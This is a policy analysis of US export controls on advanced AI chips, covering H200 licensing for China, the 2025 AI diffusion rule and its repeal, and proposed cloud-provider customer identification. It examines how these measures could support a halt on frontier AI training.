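In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a far stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 GB/s.

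| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H200 passes, at about three-quarters of each limit. AMD's MI325X is less than 1% under the TPP limit, which suggests that officials chose that limit to fit it. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H200, and is well over both limits. Nvidia had also asked to sell Blackwell chips in China, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

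A chip below the limits still gets the easier review only if the seller meets several conditions:

- **Supply.** Sales to China must not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume.** The total TPP of the product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States since it went on sale.
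- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, on US soil, to confirm the chip's specifications.
- **Know-your-customer checks.** The buyer must have procedures to keep military users and organisations on the Entity List from using the chips remotely. The seller must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.
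- **Model weights.** A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass the weights of a model trained on them (the learned numbers that make up the model) to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

The volume cap partly solves the problem of purpose-built chips. Because the cap is half of a chip's American sales, it would be zero for a chip like Nvidia's H20, which was sold only in China. BIS also limited the easier review to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so a new chip designed to score 20,999 would not qualify. But a new chip that stayed below the 2023 thresholds would still not need a licence.

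For a halt, the cap has the same flaw as Moolenaar's proposal for China's total compute, because it sets a relative limit rather than an absolute one. It also counts American purchases back to the product's launch, so stopping US training would not reduce the allowance.

None of the conditions limits what a buyer may train. A Chinese company could meet all of them and still use its H200s to train the most capable model in the world. BIS could add a condition banning training runs above a halt's threshold, but it would need a way to check what data centres in China were running.

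The easier review covers only exports from the United States. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, every H200 bound for China must first enter the United States, where it is inspected and the government collects a 25% import duty (Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). This detour would help with a halt because customs officers could hold chips already on their way, but the duty also gives the US government revenue from each sale it allows.

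### How BIS used its discretion

By 11 May 2026, Nvidia and AMD had asked to export 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved nearly 880,000. Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*). Together, the approved chips could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the scale of Grok 4, in about 17 days at 40% utilisation. A run ten times larger would take less than six months.

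Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that the Commerce Department defends these decisions by pointing to the "significant additional national security-related requirements" in the January rule. Those requirements depend heavily on what sellers and buyers say about themselves. Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as low in every application, Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*. Yet when New York Times reporters visited the offices in China of two approved buyers, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix, they found them empty. In April Nvidia also applied to sell more than 40,000 H200s to a company with ties to Megaspeed, which is now under criminal investigation for chip smuggling.

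Commerce shared its proposed terms with Nvidia early in 2026, and two of the Chinese buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, sent back edits through Nvidia, according to The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026), which cites Reuters and a congressional committee. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but in a halt the Chinese buyers would be the companies the rule was meant to stop.

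### What reached China

Beijing held back most of the H200s that Washington had approved. Its state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve each purchase and for months let almost nothing in. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in mid-July that Nvidia had begun shipping H200s to China, but only in minimal quantities so far. That month, *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that Beijing was ready to allow limited purchases, which analysts saw as a temporary way to ease a shortage of training chips.

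ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s over the summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, or about 96,000 H200s at an assumed $25,000 a chip. Sales to China in the previous quarter were less than 1% of its data centre revenue, so the total for the two quarters is probably no more than 140,000 chips.

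The US Commerce Department could stop direct sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies by denying new export licences and suspending or revoking existing ones. It has restricted these sales before. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to export chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. In April 2025 the US government extended the requirement to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules.

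A much larger number of chips may be just outside the mainland. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland (Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). At $25,000 each they would be worth $15 billion, more than four times the most Nvidia could have earned from such sales. So if the stockpile exists, Nvidia or its distributors probably still own most of it. That fits an earlier Financial Times report that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

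US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so the export that a licence controls has already happened for any chip there. The US government could still order an American owner not to hand the chip over to Chinese developers, but it would have little power over a Chinese owner. If Chinese developers received all 600,000 chips, the compute they own for frontier training would grow by about a quarter.

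### A forecast that depended on Beijing

Early in 2026, the AI policy researcher Erich Grunewald forecast how much compute China would acquire that year, excluding rented chips. His central estimate was 320,000 B300-equivalents (the B300 is a later Blackwell chip), with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legal H200 imports to supply about 60% of the total and Huawei's domestic chips about 25%. He expected the rest to come from smuggling and from Huawei chips that foreign factories made illegally.

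If one B300 equals about 2.5 H100s, his forecast amounts to some 480,000 H200s. China seems to have received less than a third of that by late October, and Nvidia then stopped. If the other sources delivered what he forecast, the H200's share would be at most about 30%.

Grunewald correctly expected Washington to approve sales. BIS approved far more chips than he thought would arrive, but Beijing kept them out. Similarly, hardly any H20 sales resulted when the US government lifted its ban in 2025. The low import figures for 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how well US controls work. They also give no reason to expect low imports during a halt, because Beijing can drop its refusal. Once American developers had stopped, every H200 would help Chinese developers catch up, and Beijing would have more reason to let the chips in.

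### Chinese-owned data centres in South-east Asia

ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in South-east Asia, more than BIS had approved for the whole of China. BIS returned the applications without action, meaning it neither approved nor denied them and the companies could apply again.

The January rule left sales to Chinese companies' sites outside China and Macau under a presumption of denial. Its easier review covers only buyers located in China or Macau. Alibaba could therefore hope for a licence to install H200s in Hangzhou but not in Johor, even though it could rent better chips in Johor from someone else.

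Beijing, meanwhile, wanted most of the licensed chips kept off the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Hong Kong was about the only place that suited both governments, which may explain the reported stockpile. But it was a poor place to use the chips because its data centres have limited power. Tom's Hardware calculates that 500,000 H200s in servers need about 625 megawatts before cooling, and that all of Hong Kong's data centres together have about 581 megawatts.

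For a halt, BIS would have to refuse license applications instead of returning them without action. By the same calculation, 1.12 million H200s would need about 1.4 gigawatts of power. That supply would take time to build, but Chinese companies have good reason to build it while they can still hope for approval.

### Fixed limits or case-by-case licensing

Under a fixed performance limit, everyone knows in advance what is legal, and an official cannot approve a faster chip as a favour. But chip designers can also build chips that stay just within the limit, and Nvidia had one, the A800, ready within weeks of the October 2022 rule. Officials with discretion can respond to a new chip much faster, but they can reverse themselves just as fast. The US government banned the H20 in April 2025, released it three months later, and agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 five months after that.

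Licences are also valuable in negotiations. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" (The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). During a halt, Beijing would offer more for chips that it could use to overtake the United States, and Nvidia, having lost much of its American market for training chips, would lobby harder for permission to sell.

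Each year of chip sales to Chinese companies would add to the stock that a halt could not take out of use. There is still a serious argument for selling. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that some stakeholders want to remove controls so that Chinese companies rely more on American suppliers, while others fear this would fill gaps in China's own supply of advanced chips. Someone planning a halt might be tempted to sell now, weaken Huawei's market, and cut off supplies when the halt begins, but the chips already sold would keep working.

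Congress could limit Commerce's discretion. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would make Commerce require licences for certain chips (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). A licence requirement alone would do little to support a halt, since BIS already had one when it approved the 880,000. The law would also have to require BIS to refuse licences, and let it tighten the limits, but not loosen them, without asking Congress. Restrictions could then still come as quickly as the April 2025 order, but a reversal like the one that July would be much harder.

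Such a law should limit the total TPP sold to Chinese buyers each year as well as the performance of each chip. The total should include chips too slow to need a licence today, because enough of them add up to a great deal of compute. Nvidia got round the per-chip threshold with the H20, but under an annual limit it would gain nothing by designing a weaker chip and selling more of them. BIS already adds up TPP this way for its 50% cap. For a halt, it would have to replace the percentage with a fixed number at or near zero.

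BIS would also need to cancel the licences it has already granted, which its regulations allow it to do without notice. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping did not cancel them, and its next chief executive could resume shipments.

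## Licensing chip sales worldwide: the 2025 AI diffusion rule

If BIS refused every licence for Chinese buyers, a developer in Paris or Bangalore could still order as many Nvidia chips as it could pay for. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, the only attempt so far to cover such buyers, would have waived or rationed licences according to the buyer's country. BIS never enforced it, but anyone designing a halt that reaches beyond China would probably start from its text.

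### Exempt, rationed and embargoed countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its performance density was at least 5.92. The rules for each buyer depended on where it was located and where its ultimate parent was headquartered.

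| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the UK | No licence and no limit, once the buyer had signed a certificate |
| Rationed | All other countries, including India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Poland and Portugal | Presumption of approval up to a national quota, then refusal |
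| Embargoed | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

The quota limited the chips installed in each rationed country to a total of 790,000,000 TPP over the period from 2025 to 2027. BIS could double the quota for a government that gave assurances about protecting the chips.

A low-volume exception let each buyer in a rationed country, such as a university or research organisation, import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. BIS treated all companies under the same ultimate parent as one buyer, so a developer could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries.

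The quota was measured in TPP, so faster chips used it up sooner. Chips below the rule's thresholds did not count towards it, so a country with a quota could have filled a data centre with H20s without using any of it.

### What a country's quota could train

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the quota converts to a round number:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, those chips perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. A run the size of Grok 4 would then take:

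5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

So a run on that scale fits inside the quota if one developer gets every chip in the country and can wait most of a year. Banks, hospitals and cloud companies would normally want some of the chips, but a government with a national AI programme could give them all to that developer.

| Allowance | H100s | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ | Days for 5 × 10²⁷ |
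|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, one buyer for one year | 1,700 | 8,600 | 86,000 |
| National quota | 50,000 | 290 | 2,900 |
| National quota, doubled | 100,000 | 145 | 1,450 |
| One vetted national company, end of 2026 | 270,000 | 54 | 540 |
| One vetted national company, 2027 | 320,000 | 46 | 460 |

BIS wanted these countries to be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier". Officials enforcing a halt would instead have to calculate the quota from the halt's own threshold. For a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations to take at least three years, a country could have no more than about 13,000 H100s, or 210 million TPP, roughly a quarter of the 2025 quota. If the threshold were ten times higher, the 2025 quota would be strict enough, since a run at that threshold would take eight years.

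Both calculations leave out chips that a country imported before 2025, which BIS did not count, and chips that two countries might pool. A designer would have to subtract the existing stock from the quota, which would leave some countries with no quota.

### Larger allowances for vetted companies

The quota applied only to buyers that BIS had not vetted. A company could instead apply to become a validated end user. BIS checked the company's ownership, security and customers in advance, then let it receive chips without separate licences. BIS offered two versions of this status for data centres.

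The universal version was for companies from the United States and the exempt countries. It let them build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but they could put no more than 25% of their total computing power in rationed countries and no more than 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of it in the United States. A US cloud company with a million H100-equivalents could have placed up to 70,000 in India and up to 250,000 in all the rationed countries together, including India.

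The national version was also open to companies from the rationed countries. Each authorisation covered one country and capped the company at 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) at the start of 2025, rising to 5,064 million (320,000 H100s) in 2027. Chips bought under an authorisation did not count towards the national quota, and several companies could hold authorisations in the same country. Two companies in the UAE could together have had 640,000 H100s by 2027, almost 13 times the basic quota.

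BIS set the ceilings about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced developers to need. That lag lasts only while those developers keep needing larger clusters. If American training had stopped at the start of 2026, companies subject to the ceilings would have been allowed clusters as large as the most advanced developers were expected to need at that point by about the start of 2027. BIS would have to freeze the ceilings on the day a halt began, and probably lower them.

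In return for these allowances, vetted companies accepted limits on training large models that come closer to the purpose of a halt than anything else in US chip rules. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces the limits as they still stood in August 2026. Without permission from BIS, a vetted company could not use 10²⁶ operations or more to train a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) outside the United States and the exempt countries, or rent out chips for such a run to a company headquartered outside those countries. It could still run finished models for customers and fine-tune a large model with up to 25% of the original training operations.

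The condition regulated how companies used chips as well as who had them. Vetted companies also had to report every advanced chip by facility twice a year and let BIS audit their records and sites. In a halt, rules like these would allow a data centre in Mumbai to keep serving hospitals while forbidding it from training a new frontier model. Nobody knows whether auditors could reliably distinguish such training from permitted work, because BIS never put the condition into practice.

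### The control on model weights

The diffusion rule also required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. By default, BIS would refuse a licence if the recipient came from outside the exempt countries. Companies from exempt countries could store such weights anywhere except in embargoed countries, if the facility met security standards.

BIS extended this control abroad with a new foreign direct product rule, which treated model weights as a product of the data centre used to train them. If a developer in Abu Dhabi trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips, the weights would fall under US export law even if no American had worked on them.

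A halt would need some control of this kind, because a foreign developer that obtained the weights of the best American model could continue training from there without repeating the compute used to train it. Foreign developers could still distill the model, since the rule placed no new limits on customers who query a model over the internet.

However, the weights control had three large gaps as a way to stop foreign training. It applied only when a developer exported the weights or transferred them to someone else, so a developer could train any model and keep the weights where they were. It did not apply to models with published weights. It also exempted any closed model that was no more capable than the best published one, so each strong open model from DeepSeek or Moonshot would have raised the threshold for control. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model when an equally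 good one was free. That reasoning makes sense for preventing theft, but a halt must also prevent the training of the open model.

### From publication to repeal

BIS published the rule in January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. That left ample time for a buying rush, so BIS announced that exports from 13 January onward would count against the quotas. A country that rushed to buy chips would only use up its allowance early. A halt could backdate its quotas in the same way, but this would not stop a buyer from importing more than its whole quota before the deadline.

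Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025). The administration preferred to negotiate country by country. Within hours of Trump's arrival in the Middle East that week, Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Saudi Arabia (Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*). The 2023 licence requirement for the UAE and Saudi Arabia stayed in force, as the law firm O’Melveny pointed out.

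The replacement for the diffusion rule never arrived. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* had suggested that it might be a stricter worldwide licence with no country tiers. A draft from early 2026 went partway in that direction by sorting buyers by cluster size. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Larger buyers would have had to accept on-site inspections by US officials. Buyers who wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have needed an agreement between governments and had to invest in American data centres.

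For a halt, that draft had one advantage over the diffusion rule, because it would have covered large European buyers. But it would have made investment the condition for the biggest clusters, and it would not have limited training. The Commerce Department withdrew it in March.

The diffusion rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026. Before then, an administration that wanted worldwide licensing could have revived it by announcing that BIS would enforce it. BIS formally rescinded it in the November rule, noting that it "has never been enforced" (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). National Law Review (2026) lists what the rescission removed.

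| Removed in November 2026 | What a halt would use it for |
|---|---|
| Country tiers, with their quotas | Refusing chips to countries such as India, and capping each country's total |
| Data centre authorisations | Banning large training runs and counting chips by facility |
| Certificate for buyers in exempt countries | Attaching conditions to sales in Europe |
| Low-volume exception | Letting small buyers carry on without licences |
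| Weights control and its foreign direct product rule | Keeping American models from becoming a base for foreign training |

BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which still applies to a chip from TSMC after a foreign company builds it into a server. BIS therefore still has jurisdiction over a chip bound for Paris, and would only need to add a requirement that the seller get a licence. It also kept an exception that lets companies outside the embargoed countries make and store advanced chips without a licence for every step. A halt would need this exception to avoid disrupting the chip supply chain.

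The government can still act against a particular model without the weights control, as it showed with its directive to Anthropic in June 2026. New licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and for large rentals to Chinese companies, also restrict some of the transactions that the diffusion rule would have restricted. Neither requirement applies to a French company that buys or rents chips for itself in France.

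### Objections from sellers and buyers

Nvidia attacked the rule the day it was announced, calling it "unprecedented and misguided" in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). It argued that the rule would do nothing for American security, because the United States wins by sharing its technology. But BIS had evidence that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and a worldwide licence would have shown officials where chips were going. The later allegations against Megaspeed in Singapore strengthen BIS's case. Nvidia also warned that the rule would squander America's technological lead, but that objection carries less weight in a halt, which already accepts some risk to that lead.

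The Trump administration complained of "burdensome new regulatory requirements" when it dropped the rule, but BIS had expected only about 800 additional filings. A halt would probably produce more, because it would also have to cover the countries the rule exempted.

Foreign governments objected mainly to being ranked. The European Commission says in ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". The rule exempted only ten of the EU's 27 members, so a quota would have applied to a data centre in Lisbon but not to one in Madrid. The gigawatt cluster planned in Portugal could hold about 700,000 H100s, 14 times the national quota.

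BIS could answer that Portugal's government might double the quota and that Portuguese companies might apply for vetting. But both depended on US approval, which is what the Europeans disliked. A halt would put the United States in a somewhat better position, because it would be asking Portugal to accept a limit that already bound American companies. It could also stop ranking countries and treat them all alike, but Portugal would still have had no say in where Congress set the threshold.

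The most serious objection is that countries whose chip purchases the rule limited would buy from China instead. Nvidia and AMD warned of this, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not count on the United States for AI.

For the next year or two, China will have few AI chips to sell abroad. Its developers already rent about a million H100-equivalents in other countries, and a memory shortage limits Huawei's production. Any chip Huawei exported would leave one fewer for Chinese developers, so the total compute outside US control would hardly change. BIS also tried to discourage the use of Chinese chips. It required vetted companies to end their dependence on them, and when it abandoned the diffusion rule, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910 chips risked violating US export controls.

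The objection becomes much stronger in a longer halt. Foreign customers would give Chinese chipmakers the money to expand, and a buyer that the United States had cut off completely would have no reason to keep avoiding Huawei. If a quota still allowed chips for ordinary commercial work, American suppliers would keep some leverage over that buyer.

### Mistral and the Institute of Foundation Models

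The diffusion rule would have done almost nothing to stop Mistral. France was exempt, so Mistral could have signed one certificate and then bought as many chips as it wanted. The certificate barred the buyer from passing the chips to companies from other groups, or renting them to those companies for large closed training runs, but did not limit the buyer's own training. With the gigawatt cluster planned in France, Mistral could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. The rule would have left a British developer, or Cohere in Toronto, just as free to train.

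| Developer | Licence for H100s in December 2026 | Under the diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, France | Not needed | Not needed, after a certificate |
| A developer in India | Not needed | Needed above about 1,700 a year, within the national quota |
| Institute of Foundation Models, UAE | Needed, with a presumption of approval | As for India |
| DeepSeek, China | Needed, reviewed case by case | Needed, with a presumption of denial |

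BIS could restrict Mistral by writing a new version of the rule that leaves France off the exempt list, which would put the country under a quota. It could also keep France exempt and require buyers to promise in the certificate not to train models above the halt's threshold. The promise is the better option for an ally, since Mistral could keep buying chips to serve its customers. But it would bind only companies that wanted new chips, and BIS would need French officials to help check compliance.

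Either change would be hard to impose on an unwilling ally. The exempt list also included the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, and the United States depends on all three to keep chips and chipmaking machines from China. A quarrel with them over their own AI companies could weaken the controls on China, which matter most. If France were willing to cooperate, it could pass its own halt, which would also cover the chips Mistral already has.

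The Institute of Foundation Models, a UAE-backed developer, would have faced more obstacles. If BIS had treated it as an Emirati company, it would have had to share the national quota with other buyers or use a vetted company's chips. Even then, the ban on large training runs might not have stopped it, because the ban covered closed models and the institute develops open-source AI. It could have argued that a model it intended to publish was never covered.

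David Bellamy, a research scientist at the institute, estimated in September 2026 that its model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic (WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). He was judging his own employer's work, but if he is right, the gap is already smaller than the 12 months BIS had planned for.

BIS could restrict the institute more easily than it could restrict Mistral, because chips for the UAE already need a licence. Officials could begin refusing applications without creating a new requirement. Refusals would harm the United States diplomatically and financially. Tom's Hardware reports that, in return for earlier licences, the UAE and Saudi Arabia had to match every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar in the United States. They would have little reason to keep investing there if chip shipments stopped.

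Bellamy opposes a freeze because he thinks it would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. A halt with a fixed threshold need not do that, since the institute could keep training until it reached the level where the Americans had stopped. But under chip quotas, a developer without enough chips may never reach the threshold, while OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their existing models and the data centres to sell them from.

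## Identifying who rents computing power from cloud providers

A developer that cannot buy chips can rent them from a cloud provider, and many of the chips for rent are in the United States. A provider in Virginia could turn away a company from Hangzhou, but only if it knows who its customer is.

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty would require cloud providers to identify who rents their chips, but not to refuse anyone. Stopping a foreign developer from renting chips would take a second rule that bans the rental or requires a licence for it. As of December 2026, the United States has neither rule for data centres on its own soil, apart from sanctions and narrow bans on helping weapons programmes and military intelligence.

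### Why renting out chips is not an export

In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that selling computing time over the internet was outside the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It was also not the exporter if a customer sent its results abroad. By that reasoning, a provider in Virginia does not export a model when its customer downloads the finished weights to Hangzhou.

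The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to foreign customers who use software on an American server without downloading it. DeButts (2014) explained in a commentary on the opinions that providers did not have to police their users.

The 2009 opinion kept one exception. Americans need a licence for any service they know will directly help make missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable, so a provider cannot ignore strong warning signs.

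BIS wrote both opinions years before it began controlling AI chips in October 2022. Under those opinions, a Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's B200 chips can legally rent thousands of them in Virginia.

The AI diffusion rule would have narrowed this gap indirectly, through its control on model weights. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed certain rentals would lead to an illegal export of weights. That would have kept American providers from renting out chips for some Chinese training runs. The November 2026 rule that rescinded it covers rentals only from foreign data centres, whose operators must now show chip sellers how they check their customers. Renting chips in a US data centre is still not an export. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the new rule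 narrows the old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

### How much foreign developers rent in the United States

Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres in the United States or in third countries. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, treats these as separate gaps because BIS can attach conditions to chips exported to Malaysia or Japan but has little power over chips that stay in the United States. Even a sale to a Chinese company's American subsidiary is not an export if the chips stay in the country.

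The evidence for renting in third countries is good. Tan cites a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. At 40% utilisation, Tencent's chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 14 months, while INF Tech's would take more than seven years.

Much less is known about renting inside the United States. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably do rent there, but that they prefer other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

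King estimated how much compute Chinese companies could be renting from clouds worldwide. She started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not run clouds, which left 16 million, and then the capacity set aside for US frontier developers, which left 11 million. A further adjustment brought her estimate of the compute available to rent commercially to about 9 million.

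That figure is an upper bound because it assumes Chinese companies rented everything on offer. King's lower figure, 670,000, comes from reported deals, and she thinks the true amount is probably close to it. Neither figure separates chips in the United States from chips in other countries, such as Malaysia, or includes customers from outside China, such as French or Emirati companies. Cloud providers may know more, but as far as King knows, they do not share their totals with the government.

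A halt could add a lot to the supply of computing power for rent. King's subtraction implies that US frontier developers had about 5 million H100-equivalents of cloud capacity. They would still need many of those chips to serve users, but if they gave up a fifth, providers would have about a million H100-equivalents to rent to others, almost as much as China rents from all countries today.

In May 2026 Tan recommended closing both gaps at once, because restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to move to American ones. In November BIS restricted only the foreign ones. It is too early to tell whether tenants are moving, but under a halt, cheaper American chips and stricter rules abroad would both give them reason to move.

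There are also reasons to leave the American gap open for now. Tan notes that US intelligence agencies can legally collect information from American cloud providers about foreign customers, which may help them follow Chinese developers' progress. He also warns that Beijing could retaliate against cloud controls by restricting rare earths. Rented chips would also be easier to shut off in a halt. A provider could cut off a Chinese company's access to chips in Virginia the day the halt began, whereas chips the company had bought and installed in Hangzhou would keep working. The company would still have any model it had already downloaded.

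### The 2024 customer identification proposal

The main US attempt to make cloud providers identify their customers began as a measure against hackers, who rented American servers and switched servers before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added identity checks by foreign resellers and reports on AI training.

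The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in one proposed rule. It covered American companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. It would have worked as follows:

1. Each provider writes a customer identification programme. It collects every customer's name, address, email, telephone number, internet addresses, and means and source of payment, but need not ask for a national identity number.
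2. It works out which customers are foreign, then verifies them and their beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is an individual who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it. The provider can choose its own methods if they give it a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is.
3. It decides in advance what to do when verification fails, including when to refuse or close an account. It keeps its records for two years after the customer last uses the account or closes it.
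4. It sells through a foreign reseller only if the reseller has a programme of the same standard. If evidence shows that the reseller is not following its programme, the provider must end the relationship within 30 days.
5. It tells Commerce when it knows that a foreign customer could use its service to train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers send their reports through the American provider. Commerce would set the technical definition of such a model later, possibly including a compute threshold.
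6. It certifies each year that its programme is up to date, and states how often it failed to verify a foreign customer.

A provider that did all this could still rent chips to DeepSeek. Commerce would learn DeepSeek's name and that a training run existed, but the provider would not need permission.

The proposal included a separate power to block or restrict accounts. Commerce could use it against a foreign person or country only after finding significant use of American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, so training a powerful chatbot would not be enough. Any such decision would take effect 30 days after publication.

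The proposal also left out foreign subsidiaries of American providers, so a US cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary would have had no duties. It would have let providers apply for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that they followed good security practices against abuse. That exemption makes sense for stopping hackers, but a provider with excellent security could still host a foreign training run.

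Some companies that commented on an earlier version doubted that identity checks would work, because skilled attackers know how to avoid them. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, also argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. This objection is weaker for AI training. A hacker may need one server for a few days and can use a stolen identity, while a frontier developer needs thousands of chips for months. Providers want to know who will pay a bill that large, and many of the Chinese rental contracts in South-east Asia last five to seven years.

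Commerce has not finalized the rule, which the AGORA database of AI laws still lists as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had been the direct basis for the reseller checks and training reports. His own 2021 order still provides a basis for requiring providers to identify direct customers. A president could restore the basis for the other two requirements with a new order, but BIS expected to give providers a year to comply, and a halt would need the checks much sooner.

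### The May 2025 guidance on AI training

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned the diffusion rule in May 2025, it also warned companies about existing controls on weapons and military intelligence. It said that some AI training work for customers from China, the other D:5 countries or Macau may need a licence if the company knows that the model is for such a use.

Crowell & Moring lists three situations in which this could happen. One is a sale of chips to a foreign cloud provider that the seller knows will use them to train such a model. Another, which Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* calls "support", covers contracts, services and employment by Americans. Support can include a rental in Virginia, because the test is whether an American provides the service, not whether anything leaves the country.

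The guidance covers too little to extend a halt abroad. An American provider would need a licence to help a Chinese military intelligence agency train a model, but not to help DeepSeek or Mistral train a commercial one. Because providers have no general duty to identify their customers, even an honest provider may never learn that it needs a licence.

BIS might be able to use the military-intelligence controls more aggressively. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that the June 2026 directive to Anthropic relied on them. BIS could send a similar letter to a cloud provider, naming a foreign customer it must not serve without a licence. The letter could take effect the same day, but the provider might challenge it in court. IAPS considers it unclear whether current powers cover remote access even to the AI models in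 that directive.

### What a provider can observe

The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 claimed that a cloud provider could not see which application a customer was running. Providers today generally say that they do not monitor customers' work, partly to protect privacy, but Tan points out that they technically can. They also learn a lot without inspecting customers' programs, because they have to send bills and keep the machines running.

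| What the provider can observe | What it can learn | What it may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | Which company signed the contract | Whether that company is acting for another |
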